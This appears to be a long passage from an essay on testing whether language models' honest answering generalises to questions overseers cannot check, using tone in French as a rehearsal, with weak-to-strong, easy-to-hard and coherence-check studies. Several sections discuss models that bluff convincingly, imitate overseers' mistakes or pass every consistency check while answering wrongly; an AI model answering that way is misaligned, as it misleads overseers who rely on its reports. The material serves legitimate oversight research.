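Suppose a team wants a model to answer a precise question about tone, such as "Was the author angry?" or "Would most readers think the author was angry?", for texts in a language that nobody on the team can read. The team can't score those answers, but it can first run the same training in French and hire French speakers to grade the results. This is a *held-out test*, an experiment in which one kind of question, here tone, gets no training labels and graders mark the answers to it only after training is over. Christiano proposed it in 2021 as a way to resolve the question mark in his grid.

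### Running the test

For tone in French, the procedure could go like this:

1. Choose a base model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had any training in answering questions. Check that it predicts French well.
2. Have bilingual speakers write correct answers to questions about French grammar and definitions, and train one copy of the model on them. Withhold every label for tone.
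3. Train a second copy on the same material plus correct answers about tone.
4. Ask both copies, and the original base model, about the tone of a fresh set of passages.
5. Have bilingual speakers grade the answers without knowing which model wrote which.

A base model is necessary because a finished commercial assistant has already been trained on many sorts of questions, and an outside team can't be sure that none were about tone. Withholding the tone labels also takes some care. Larousse marks *c'est malin !* as ironic, so training definitions copied from it would include a few answers about tone. If the overseers of the unreadable language will have a dictionary as good, the team could reasonably leave such labels in, but it should then score the labelled phrases separately.

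If the first copy gets 90 per cent on grammar and 70 per cent on tone, it may have failed to carry honest answering over to the new kind of question, or tone may just be harder. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* therefore recommends staying within one category and comparing a model that trained on it with a model that didn't. Both copies face the same passages and graders, so the difficulty of tone affects both scores. The team can repeat the exercise with definitions held out, and then with grammar.

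The second copy also helps to separate two kinds of failure. If it judges tone well after seeing some labels, the underlying model probably already had most of the knowledge, and a poor score from the first copy suggests that it failed to report that knowledge. If both copies do badly, the model may be unable to judge tone in French, and the test gives little evidence about honesty.

Three categories is very few for machine learning, where models usually generalise from a large and varied set of examples. Christiano kept the number small on purpose because he expects that people overseeing advanced systems will face only a few real jumps to new kinds of question, and a test with a thousand categories would not be practice for that problem.

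He also suggested dividing the material in other ways:

| What changes | The model trains on | The graders test it on |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of question | Grammar and definitions | Tone |
| Language pair | German and Spanish | French |
| Reading level | First to eighth grade | College |
| Genre | Fiction and news | Informal dialogue |

The language split suits a team that has fluent speakers of some languages but not of the one it cares about. It is probably an easier test than the first row, where the model has never seen correct answers about tone, because here it can see them in German and Spanish and so learns what sort of answer people want. The genre split removes a different kind of help, the narrator's description of how a line is spoken. A novelist may write that Léa laughed or snapped as she said *C'est malin*, but her text message contains only the two words and a full stop.

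Christiano wasn't sure which split to start with, and thought it would be important to understand any differences in their results. One worry about all of them is that "tone" or "college reading level" may not resemble "questions that people can't answer" in the ways that determine how a model generalises. For a closer match, he suggested technical language, which most bilingual people can't translate.

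### How much of the gap the model recovers

As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose the graders mark 300 answers from each model. The base model gets 58 per cent right, the copy with no tone labels gets 70 per cent, and the copy with tone labels gets 82 per cent. The tone labels were worth 24 points over the base model, and training on grammar and definitions alone achieved 12 of them:

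share of the gap recovered = (70 − 58) / (82 − 58) = 12 / 24 = 0.5

So the model recovered half of the gap without seeing a single correct answer about tone.

With only 300 passages, that half is a rough estimate. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 70 per cent and 300 items, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300), or about 2.6 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the true score could easily be anywhere from 65 to 75 per cent.

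The share of the gap depends on three such scores and is less certain than any of them. If each model answered its own random sample of 300 passages, the 95 per cent interval for the share would run from roughly 25 to 75 per cent. With 1,200 passages each, it would run from about 37 to 63 per cent. Giving all the models the same passages usually narrows the interval too, because a passage that is hard for one model is often hard for the others, so the differences between their scores vary less.

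Even these intervals account only for chance in the choice of passages. Two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models, so the team should repeat the training several times. And if all 300 passages come from three novels, they contain less information than 300 passages from different writers.

The team should report the raw scores next to the share of the gap recovered. If tone labels raise the score only from 58 to 60 per cent, and the copy without them also reaches 60, that copy has recovered the whole gap but still gets 40 per cent of its answers wrong. A gap of two points is also far too small to measure with 300 passages.

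The errors can help show whether the copy without tone labels has picked up the instrumental policy. To check, the team can have people who know no French judge the same passages with only a pocket dictionary. If this copy's wrong answers match theirs much more often than the wrong answers of the copy with tone labels do, that would be some evidence that it has learned to answer as the overseer would.

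### Forecasts from 2021

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano guessed that in the simplest version, a model trained on two categories wouldn't generalise to the third. He thought success was much more likely if people also trained the model to give plausible answers about tone. He put the chance of a strong positive result at "maybe ~50%".

Jonathan Uesato gave the longest reply, and his side of the exchange appears in *All of Jonathan Uesato's Comments + Replies*. He put the probability of a negative result at more than 80 per cent, but called this a really rough number off the top of his head. He thought the model would probably get a fair number of tone questions right, and that many people would find this impressive. But he also expected some plausible wrong answers, and more of them than from a model trained directly on tone. He thought it would be irresponsible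 to use the model for important decisions that affect society.

The two forecasts may therefore differ partly because Uesato and Christiano set different thresholds for a positive result. In the illustration, a model that recovers half the gap has generalised, but it still answers wrongly 30 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for the copy with tone labels. Uesato would presumably call that a negative result. Christiano might well agree, because his larger purpose required answers that reflect everything the system knows.

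The second copy is also an imperfect standard, because correct answers about tone can teach the model new facts about French or about what the graders mean by "angry", as well as draw out knowledge it already has. The missing 12 points in the illustration could come from either effect. Uesato thought the ideal comparison would be with a model that had direct supervision on tone but gained no new information from it, and conceded that this notion was fuzzy.

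Another commenter asked what to conclude if a model gave coherent but wrong answers 10 per cent of the time after training on correct answers, and 17 per cent of the time after training only for coherence. Christiano said he would tentatively count this as a negative result, but would also want to know whether the gap shrank as models grew and what the wrong answers looked like. The team could reduce this problem by giving the second copy only a handful of tone labels, since ten examples can show a model what kind of answer people want without teaching it much French.

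The two men agreed that a failure would count against the hope that honest answering generalises by itself from questions people can check to questions they can't, but not against methods such as debate, which try to help people check more. Christiano also anticipated the reply that a bigger model would do better. He thought a failure would still be informative, because the model already uses its knowledge of tone to predict text. He was sceptical of anyone who accepted that current models generalise badly from a few categories but expected future ones to succeed just because they were smarter.

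More than five years later, nobody appears to have published the test with tone as the held-out category, so we don't know whose forecast was better. The closest experiments varied either the quality of the labels or the difficulty of the questions.

### Learning from a weak teacher

A team without French speakers might decide to label tone anyway, with a pocket dictionary, and accept that many labels will be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of this at OpenAI, using a small language model as the bad teacher and a much larger one as the student. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. Their measure is like the one in the illustration, except that it starts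 from the teacher's score:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

A student that only copied its teacher, errors and all, would score 0.

The models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The researchers converted 22 language benchmarks into questions with two possible answers. On these, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as good as GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. It typically recovered nearly 80 per cent when the training objective included an extra term that encouraged confident predictions. So a model can be much more accurate than the labels it learns from, presumably because it can already do the task fairly well and the labels mainly indicate which task to do.

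The benchmarks included sentiment analysis, which is the closest to tone, but also ethics, common sense and logical inference between sentences, so the typical figures are weak evidence about tone in particular. Results were much worse for reward modelling, where a model has to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. These poorer results may be relevant to tone, which also depends on how people react to a text. None of the improved methods worked consistently in every setting.

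Burns and colleagues also warned that their students may have had an easier task than models taught by people will. A large model has had little reason to learn what mistakes a small model makes, so it can't readily imitate them. But it has read an enormous amount of human writing, and future models will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes. An overseer who always takes *malin* as a compliment makes a simple, regular mistake that a capable model could learn quickly. If the model did learn it, the 80 per cent could be too optimistic when the teacher is a person with a dictionary.

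*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives some theoretical support to the same worry. It derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors in classification tasks. The main limits are the teacher's quality and the training objective, and the student should not train for too long, because it will start to fit the teacher's errors. A team that labels tone with a dictionary would therefore want to stop early, but without correct labels it would have trouble knowing when. A rehearsal in French could help it find out.

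A rehearsal in a known language can mislead evaluators if they use the correct answers to refine the method. Burns and colleagues checked their student models against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, which an overseer with no reference couldn't do. To limit this problem, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development. Anyone testing tone should do something similar, for example by adjusting the training on German and grading the French answers only once the training method is final.

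### From easy questions to hard ones

*Easy-to-hard generalization* means training a model on easy questions, which people can label correctly, in the hope that it will also correctly answer hard questions that people can't check. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tests this on science questions from primary school to college, school mathematics problems and general-knowledge trivia. In mathematics, the easy problems took two or three steps to solve and the hard ones took six to eleven.

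They compared three versions of a model on the hard questions, one given no labelled examples, one given easy examples and one given hard examples. They calculated the "supervision gap recovered" in the same way as in the illustration, with the hard examples in place of the tone labels. It was usually between 70 and 100 per cent. The result held for open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), for several ways of training, and for six human measures of difficulty, including grade level and the number of reasoning steps. In one comparison, a model given ten easy examples, such as third-grade questions, did almost as well on college questions as one given ten college examples.

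Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, regardless of how hard the question is. They also found that easy examples can be better even when hard ones are available, because hard questions cost more to label and people label them less accurately. For tone, this would favour a few hundred clear cases, such as furious letters or affectionate jokes, over the same number of disputed ones.

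They measured from the untrained strong model's score instead of a weak teacher's, since a strong model with no training on the task can already be much better than a trained weak one. Suppose that people with a pocket dictionary get 40 per cent of the passages in the illustration right. Measured from their score, the model that gets 70 per cent has recovered (70 − 40) / (82 − 40), or 71 per cent, of the gap instead of half, but much of that apparent success was there before any training.

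Hase and colleagues noticed that performance might start to fall when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) examined this more closely, with less encouraging results. It sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty using Item Response Theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard a question is from which test-takers, in this case language models, get it right. Across model families and sizes, training on one level carried over poorly to distant levels, and the drop in performance grew with the distance.

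The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures of difficulty and divided the questions into broad groups, while the later study used finer levels based on what models find hard. The same data could yield good results between neighbouring levels and poor results between distant ones. The later study also found that training on hard questions carried over badly to easy ones, which suggests that the trouble comes partly from the mismatch between training and testing, and not just from the difficulty of the questions.

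That matters for tone because a question about grammar and a question about contempt differ in kind as well as in difficulty. Neither study involved a change in kind. Third-grade and college science questions both concern facts about the world, so the results are better evidence about Christiano's reading-level split than about holding out tone altogether.

According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, a digest of recent research, training models to report their own errors generalised well to admitting hidden objectives. This is some encouraging evidence that a habit of honest reporting can carry over to a new kind of question. But describing something well takes more than being willing to admit it. A model could be willing to explain Léa's tone and still have no practice in turning what it knows about French irony into an English answer.

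Given this evidence, a current model trained on grammar and definitions would probably learn something useful about answering questions on tone, but it probably wouldn't match a model trained with tone labels. We can only guess how close it would get until somebody runs the test.

### When the explanations are already in the training text

The biggest problem with a rehearsal in French is that people have been explaining French in writing for centuries. A model's training text probably includes textbooks, dictionaries, guides like the one on antiphrase from Quebec, and forums where learners ask why somebody said *C'est malin* to a man who had just broken a plate. Christiano worried that honest answers to questions about French are very close to something the model has already read, while convincing bluffs are not. This would make honesty easier to learn in the experiment. The advantage would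 disappear for knowledge that no human has, because nobody has written honest explanations of it.

Burns and colleagues call the same problem in their own work "pretraining leakage". Their strong models had learned from text in which people performed the tasks well, so the models' knowledge may have been artificially easy to bring out. A future model might use patterns in raw data to learn things that people don't know, and that knowledge could be harder to bring out.

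How much this matters depends on which language the team wants the model for. If it is Portuguese, French is a fair trial, because the model has read plenty of explanations of both. The objection is stronger for a dialect that is widely spoken but seldom written about, and strongest for Christiano's Klingon, which no bilingual speaker has ever explained. It also casts more doubt on a success in French than on a failure. If a model can't report tone in French, with all those explanations to draw on, there is little reason to expect it to do so in Klingon.

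The objection is somewhat weaker than it first looks, because the internet also contains many confident but false explanations of French, and a model trained on both true and false explanations isn't automatically more likely to give the true ones. Christiano thought that translation differed enough from the training text for a success to be surprising, and that the objection could wait until someone had succeeded.

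As a remedy, he proposed moving to a subject the model learns by doing. One of his examples is the board game Go. A model learns to play and also to answer questions in English. People then train it on correct answers to some questions about Go, such as which groups of stones are "dead" (their owner can't save them from capture), and hold out others, such as which of two shapes is stronger. A strong player or program can then grade the model's answers.

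Go has a large literature, so the team would have to keep Go books out of the training text. Christiano's cleaner example is a model that plays the video game StarCraft and explains what is going on to a human, without having read anything about StarCraft. It would learn about the game from playing, and would have no human explanations to imitate.

These experiments are harder to set up. A language model already handles both French and English as text, but the parts of a system that play Go and speak English may be barely connected. One commenter asked how training would connect them, and suspected that the connection would fail on new kinds of question. If it did, the model would answer badly for a reason unrelated to honesty. Christiano accepted that language is the easiest place to start, but thought that other subjects would be more convincing in some ways.

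Another commenter suggested a version without a game. Researchers would first train a model to estimate the length of the shortest route between two marked points in a network of points and links. They would then train it to report the distance from the start to points along that route, but only on small networks, and check whether its reports stay correct on large ones. The model has presumably worked out something about these distances to find the whole route, and the test would show whether it can report them where it has had no practice in doing so. A simple program can calculate every correct answer, and reading about French would not help the model.

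Neither a network nor a Go board has a tone of voice. Success with either would show that a model can put into words something it never read an explanation of, and a team could add that to a good result in French. But the team would still not have tested both difficulties at once, with an attitude as hard to pin down as Léa's expressed in a language that nobody has ever explained.

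## Checking whether answers about tone fit together

After the rehearsal, the team has to use its model on texts whose tone no team member can judge. The team can still ask the model many questions and compare the answers. A *coherence check* tests whether answers agree with one another or with known facts, and the person running it doesn't need to know the right answer. Here *C'est malin* stands in for a sentence in the language the team can't read, and the overseer has only a dictionary and a grammar book.

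Software engineers have used checks like these for decades, because they often can't say in advance what a program should output. You may not know the square of 7,391, but you know that −7,391 has the same square, so a program that gives different results for the two has a fault. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed this approach, called metamorphic testing, in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that the approach is attractive because an engineer writes each rule once and can then apply it to millions of inputs without labelling any of them.

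### Four checks on *C'est malin*

The weakest check is whether the model has given the right kind of answer. If the overseer asks how Léa feels about what her brother did, the reply "*Malin* means 'clever'" fails. "She is delighted" and "She is annoyed and speaking ironically" both pass, whatever her brother did.

A somewhat stronger check, which Christiano suggests in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, is to penalise a claimed tone that seems too implausible given the sentence's literal meaning. This is risky with irony, because checking one sentence at a time would teach a model to stop reporting it. An overseer who looks up only *C'est malin* would penalise "annoyed", the correct answer after the blunder. One who also looks up the previous sentence, about the keys, can penalise "delighted" instead.

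Christiano also suggests asking about the same expression in several contexts to see whether the descriptions are consistent. They needn't be identical, since Léa's tone changes between the rescue and the blunder. Researchers who study irony already build pairs of this kind. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) used short Chinese dialogues in which the same reply follows two different remarks. In one, somebody who has eaten fried chicken all day hears "You eat so healthily!" Twenty people rated the dialogues for irony on a scale from 1 to 7. The ironic versions averaged 6.59 and the literal versions 1.59. For *(RSA)²* (2025), researchers took 50 scenarios containing an ironic remark and rewrote each by hand so that the speaker meant it literally.

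An overseer could do the same with *C'est malin*. The model's answer should change when a rescue replaces the blunder, but not when a ring replaces the keys. A model that always reports praise, or always reports irony, fails the first check.

The last check keeps the French text the same and changes the question. The overseer might ask "Is Léa annoyed?", then "Does Léa sound annoyed to you?", then "Is it false that Léa is annoyed?" A contradiction here is the strongest evidence of error, because the overseer can tell without judging the French that the first and third answers can't both be "yes". Two "yes" answers contradict each other only if the questions are true opposites. "Is Léa annoyed?" and "Is Léa amused?" aren't, because she may be both.

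### How models do on such checks

Models often contradict themselves when a question is reversed. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) put 3,394 English questions about legal texts to five models in several forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Llama-3.3-70B answered "yes" 1,289 times to the first form and 3,125 times to the second. That is 4,414 yeses for 3,394 pairs, so it must have answered "yes" to both forms in at least 1,020 pairs. Braun reports a general bias towards "no" in English, but on this pair of forms four of the five models answered "yes" too often to be consistent. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and some randomness in their answers accounts for part of the inconsistency.

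Language models still often fail to change their answer when a question is negated. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers negated questions that models had answered correctly, so that the old answer no longer fitted. The models changed their answers in only 28.9 to 62.6 per cent of cases. A model with this weakness might choose "annoyed" both when asked which word describes Léa's tone and when asked which word doesn't.

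In *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts*, Oram, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) tested how the wording of a question about emotion affects a model's answer. They took 1,195 conversations between a person seeking help and a supporter, and had each of three models write an exaggerated and a toned-down version of the person's emotion. They then asked the same model whether the person felt that way, in three increasingly assertive forms: "Is the seeker feeling…?", "Looks like the seeker is feeling… Do you agree?" and "Clearly, the seeker is feeling… Do you agree?" All three models, which were small or dated, disagreed less often as the wording became more assertive.

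Oram and colleagues count all these claims as false. That is doubtful for the toned-down versions, since a person in despair is arguably also unhappy. The experiment still works as a coherence check, because the conversation was the same each time and the right answer can't depend on whether the question contains the word "clearly".

Even trivial changes to a prompt can affect a model's answers. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), an old Llama-2 model chose among four emotions with 44.5 per cent accuracy when the prompt began with "Predict", and 41.1 per cent when it began with "Select". Listing the emotions in a different order gave 40.9 per cent. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings for ChatGPT on sarcasm. More answers can change than average accuracy suggests, because changes from wrong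 to right offset changes from right to wrong. *EmoPrefer* (2025) instead checks individual answers, testing whether a model still prefers the same description of someone's emotion when the order of the two descriptions is reversed.

### What a pass or a failure tells the overseer

To find out how well coherence checks detect wrong answers, you need a task where the right answers are known. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 checks on GPT-4 and two open models, some of them on *sentiment*, meaning how positive or negative a text is. One rule was that changing a full stop to an exclamation mark should make the sentiment stronger, and another was that changing singular words to plural should leave it the same. The researchers also had correct labels for the original sentences. The results for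 sentiment, as percentages of all the checks, were:

| | Check passed | Check failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 59 | 22 |
| Original answer wrong | 13 | 5 |

The original answer was wrong in about 18 per cent of cases, and the checks flagged 28 per cent of these. They also flagged 27 per cent of the cases where the original answer was right, so a failed check gave the researchers almost no information about whether the answer was wrong.

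Each check compares the answers to an original sentence and an altered one, so a failure may come from a wrong answer to the altered sentence or from a faulty alteration. When the researchers inspected more than 900 failures across all their tasks, they judged 62 per cent to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that had changed the meaning too much or too little.

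Tone makes that problem worse. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents it as a reasonable rule that replacing a word with a synonym of the same sentiment shouldn't change the predicted label. Suppose the overseer replaces *malin* with *astucieux*, another French word for "clever". French speakers commonly use *C'est malin* as an ironic reproach, so the new sentence may well sound more sincere, and a model that changes its answer may be right. The overseer can't tell, because the dictionary leaves out this sort of difference between words.

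Asking the same question many times is an even weaker test. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if the model repeats it in all 15 further attempts. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models with step-by-step reasoning on and off, using questions on mathematics, science and other academic subjects. Reasoning made the models more accurate, but it also made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. The probability of a match rose in all ten comparisons, in one of them from 59 to 77 per cent. If the same is true of judgements of tone, a model that reasons before it answers could misread Léa the same way every time.

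Coherence may be more useful for choosing a model than for finding its mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, across models, consistency on medical concepts was related to how prone the models were to known errors. But a model's consistency on a given concept did not predict where it would make errors.

### Training for plausible answers

Christiano wanted to use coherence checks during training as well as afterwards. The overseer would reward correct answers about grammar and definitions, as before, and would also reward answers about tone that pass the checks. This adds a middle row to his grid:

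| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A model can earn the new tick under "Tone" with either honest answers or convincing dishonest ones, but its answers about grammar and definitions must also be honest. Christiano hopes that a single policy of answering honestly is easier to learn than one of answering honestly about grammar and definitions but bluffing skilfully about tone.

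The checks could also teach the model what kind of answer people want. The overseer can ask the model to explain in English what contributes to tone, or to describe the tone of English sentences. Any English speaker can judge those replies.

Uesato, who was already pessimistic about the French experiment, was wary of this addition because rewarding plausible answers tends to produce answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct. He expected the training to make answers about tone much more plausible but only somewhat more accurate, which would make the remaining errors harder to spot. Christiano replied that nobody had really tried, for example by asking several questions about one text and checking that the answers agreed, and Uesato accepted that.

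They disagreed mainly about which policies would survive a large number of checks. Christiano argued that each new check eliminates some of the many bad ways to answer questions, until only the policies that could pass any number of checks are left. The outcome then depends on whether answering truthfully is the easiest of these policies to learn. He pictured the survivors as a few isolated points in a vast space of possible policies, though he thought this picture too optimistic if taken literally.

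Uesato didn't believe that the policies that survive the checks would be isolated from one another. He expected complete honesty to survive, but also a policy he called "coherent-but-often-inaccurate", along with every degree of inaccuracy in between. Christiano asked what such a policy would actually be. To stay coherent under questioning, a model has to understand what people mean by words like "angry" and "ironic", and that understanding is most of what honesty requires.

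Uesato also pointed out that a claim about tone is wrong if it conflicts with something known to be true, but may still be wrong if it conflicts with nothing. Christiano replied that if smaller facts completely determine the answer and the model has those facts right, an answer that agrees with them must be right. Uesato accepted the argument but thought the condition would rarely hold. It doesn't hold for *C'est malin*. The overseer can establish that the keys are in the drain, that the brother was juggling them, and that *malin* means "clever", but Léa could still be either contemptuous or affectionate.

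Christiano thought that if the whole scheme worked, one of its two parts (plausibility training or generalisation from the other subjects) would probably have worked alone. Uesato put the chance of plausibility training working alone below 1 per cent.

An experiment could narrow the gap between them. Christiano's argument is most convincing for a model that passes checks it wasn't trained on, so a team could train a model with three of the checks on *C'est malin* and test it on the fourth. In French, bilingual graders could then assess whether a model that passes the fourth check also tends to get the tone right.

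### A model with two labels swapped

Checks on the answers alone can't detect a model that judges irony perfectly but always swaps the labels "ironic" and "sincere". Such a model would call *C'est malin* ironic after the rescue and sincere after the blunder.

These answers change when the event changes and stay the same when a ring replaces the keys, as they should. After the blunder, the model answers "yes" to "Is Léa sincere?" and "no" to "Is Léa ironic?", so its answers to reversed questions are consistent too.

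Adding more checks of this sort won't distinguish the honest model from the swapped one, because both pass and fail exactly the same checks. Let *a* be 1 where the correct answer is "ironic" and 0 where it is "sincere". The honest model always answers *a*, and the swapped model always answers 1 − *a*. Some checks require two answers to be equal, and *a*₁ = *a*₂ exactly when 1 − *a*₁ = 1 − *a*₂. Other checks require them to differ, and the same reasoning applies.

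The overseer can catch the swapped model only with a fact from outside the model's answers. For example, the dictionary meanings of the words show that the keys have just gone down the drain, when sincere praise would be very odd. The overseer also knows that people mean most of what they say, so a model that labels nearly every sentence ironic probably has its labels reversed. A handful of such facts would expose the swap, and the overseer could then correct every answer by reversing it.

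The example supports Uesato's logical point, because a model can pass every internal check and still be wrong every time. But it also gives Christiano some support. If the checks left only two policies, a few outside facts would be enough to choose between them. A model is also unlikely to learn this swap, since it would have to compute the right answer and then reverse it.

A model that silently translates the French into English and judges the tone of the English is more likely to pass these checks. Suppose Léa, who always calls her brother *tu*, suddenly calls him *vous*. Both become "you", so the model reports no change of tone, however the overseer words the question. This policy is easy to learn and coherent. It judges *C'est malin* correctly, because "That's clever" is also ironic after a blunder, but it misses the switch to *vous*. It seems a fair answer to Christiano's question about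 what a coherent but often inaccurate policy would be.

Outside facts also become less useful as the distinctions between tones become finer. If a model swaps "contemptuous" and "affectionate", the facts about the drain can't reveal the mistake, because Léa could take either tone after the same blunder.

### Shuffling the turns

Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose a check that needs no dictionary at all. They work with Project CETI, which studies sperm whales, and wanted to know how anyone could tell whether a whale-to-English translator works. Their test, ShufflEval, has three steps:

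1. Divide the conversation into turns.
2. Translate each turn separately, without showing the translator the others.
3. Ask a judge whether the translated turns make more sense in their original order or in a shuffled one.

The second step is needed because a translator that sees the whole text can invent a coherent story. The researchers gave language models a Wikipedia article about a railway line in Patna, written in Santali, an Indian language. GPT-3.5 turned it into a fluent essay on wild animals. When it translated one paragraph at a time, it produced paragraphs about a forest fire, an uprising against the British, and the fable of the crow and the water pot, which make no more sense in one order than in another.

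For a text with *k* turns, there are *k*! possible orders, and *k*! − 1 of them are shuffled. Let ρ be 1 if the judge finds a given shuffled version more plausible than the original, and 0 if the judge prefers the original. Then

score = 1 − (sum of ρ over all shuffled orders) / (*k*! − 1)

The score is the share of shuffled versions that the judge ranks below the original. Guessing gives about 0.5. Six paragraphs can be shuffled into 719 other orders, so the researchers sampled ten and had the judge compare each with the original twice, swapping which version came first.

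The researchers tested this on human languages, where they could compare it with ordinary scoring. Fifteen OpenAI models translated 100 Wikipedia articles, ten from each of ten languages with little online text. The judge was GPT-5, which had picked out the true paragraph order of English articles 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4 also scored each translation against the English version of the article. Across the 1,500 combinations of article and translator, the correlation between the two scores was 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Averaging the scores for each translator raised the correlation to 0.96, and averaging them for each language raised it to 0.86.

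The researchers also had GPT-5 invent ten languages meant to be unlike any human one. Speakers of one of them, Tuliq, communicate by sending neutrinos through hundreds of kilometres of rock. The translators received a description of each language and its speakers, and translated one sentence at a time. The correlation was 0.78 across translators and 0.94 across languages.

ShufflEval therefore looks much better at ranking translators than at judging a single translation. The high correlations come from only ten languages and at most fifteen translators, and the reference scores were themselves a model's judgements. Some of the noise in the per-article figure arises because English Wikipedia articles often aren't translations of their counterparts. The test can also score a translator too low or too high. If cows only ever exchanged "I'm here. Where are you?", a perfect translator would score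 0.5. If every turn began with its number, a translator that got only the numbers right could score 1.

For tone, the main trouble is that events alone can fix the order. As an illustration, take four turns between Léa and her brother:

| Turn | Faithful translation | Flattened translation |
|---|---|---|
| Brother | Er, your keys just went down the drain. | Your keys have fallen down the drain. |
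| Léa | Oh, that's clever. | That was a mistake. |
| Brother | All right, all right, I'm getting the magnet! | I will fetch the magnet. |
| Léa | My hero. Got them? | Have you recovered the keys? |

The flattened version has lost the irony, embarrassment and teasing, but every reader would still put the accident before the magnet, so both versions should score close to 1.

A variant could remove the events and keep only the tone labels. Suppose a model labels the turns of a quarrel "teasing", "defensive", "angry" and "apologetic", and a judge sees only these labels in different orders. Four labels can be ordered in 24 ways, so there are 23 shuffles to compare with the true order. If the judge prefers the true order to 18 of them, the score is 18/23, or 0.78. If two turns have the same label, the evaluator should leave out any shuffle that is identical to the original.

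A score of 0.78 from one quarrel is weak evidence. If the labels were meaningless and the judge had a fixed ranking of all 24 orders, the true order would be equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking, so it would rank above 18 or more of the others a quarter of the time. An average of 0.78 over twenty separate quarrels would be much stronger evidence, because it would be about four standard errors above 0.5.

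This variant can also miss swapped labels. If a model swaps "angry" and "calm", it will describe a quarrel that escalates as one that calms down, and a judge may find both progressions natural.

A more basic difficulty is that the model has to label each turn without seeing the others, because otherwise it could make up a convincing emotional arc. *C'est malin* has no clear tone on its own. The evaluator could attach the same background sentence to every turn, such as "He has dropped her keys down the drain", to give the model some context without revealing the order of the turns. That would probably be enough for the model to recognise the irony, but not to tell whether Léa was still teasing her brother or had lost her temper.

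## Scoring tone with yes-or-no questions and testing the judge

An overseer who can't tell whether Léa is teasing her brother or has lost her temper could ask a second language model to judge the first model's answer. But the judge may be no better at tone than the model it grades, and "Is this answer right?" is a vague question. One remedy is to ask the judge smaller yes-or-no questions, and to test it before trusting its answers.

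Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, scored the tone of translated dialogue with yes-or-no questions and tested the judge. Translation is useful for studying tone because a model that mistakes a reproach for a compliment will often translate it as a compliment. They took 5,624 scenarios from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, covering all twelve directions between the four languages, and had ten systems translate them. Seven were general language models that received each line with a description of the scene. The other three, including Google Translate, were dedicated translation systems that received only the line.

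### Writing and scoring a checklist

Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checklist for each scenario. It received the line to translate, some of the surrounding dialogue, notes on how the two languages and cultures differ, and the existing subtitle in the other language as a hint. It was instructed to first identify what the speaker was doing (refusing, apologising, complaining), the relationship between the two people, and two or three specific ways a translation could go wrong. It then wrote the questions, wording each so that "yes" meant success.

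The questions come in three layers. The first covers literal content, such as names, quantities and who did what. The second covers purpose and tone, for example whether a complaint still works as a complaint and sounds natural. The third covers social fit, such as the level of politeness and the closeness between the speakers. Checklists averaged about 16 questions, with roughly three in the first layer, six in the second and seven in the third.

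As an illustration, here is a short checklist for Léa's *C'est malin* after the blunder, with two possible English translations:

| Layer | Question | "That is intelligent." | "Oh, well done." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal content | Does it comment on what her brother did? | Yes | Yes |
| Literal content | Are the words approving if taken literally? | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose and tone | Would he hear it as a reproach? | No | Yes |
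| Purpose and tone | Does it sound like natural English? | No | Yes |
| Social fit | Does it suit a sister talking to her brother? | No | Yes |
| Social fit | Does it avoid a serious insult? | Yes | Yes |

The score is the share of questions with a "yes":

score = questions met / all questions

So the first translation scores 3/6, or 0.5, and the second scores 1. A system's overall result is the average of its scores across all scenarios.

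Every question counts equally, which is a weakness. "What a clever idea, love!" would fail only the question about the reproach and score 5/6, or 0.83, although it reverses Léa's meaning. Haznitrama and Oh tried giving more weight to the questions that most systems failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result as a translator fell from 89.8 to 83.5 per cent, and Tiny Aya's, the smallest language model's, fell from 44.1 to 29.3, but the ranking of the ten systems stayed the same. That is reassuring about the ranking, but the questions that most systems fail aren't necessarily the most important.

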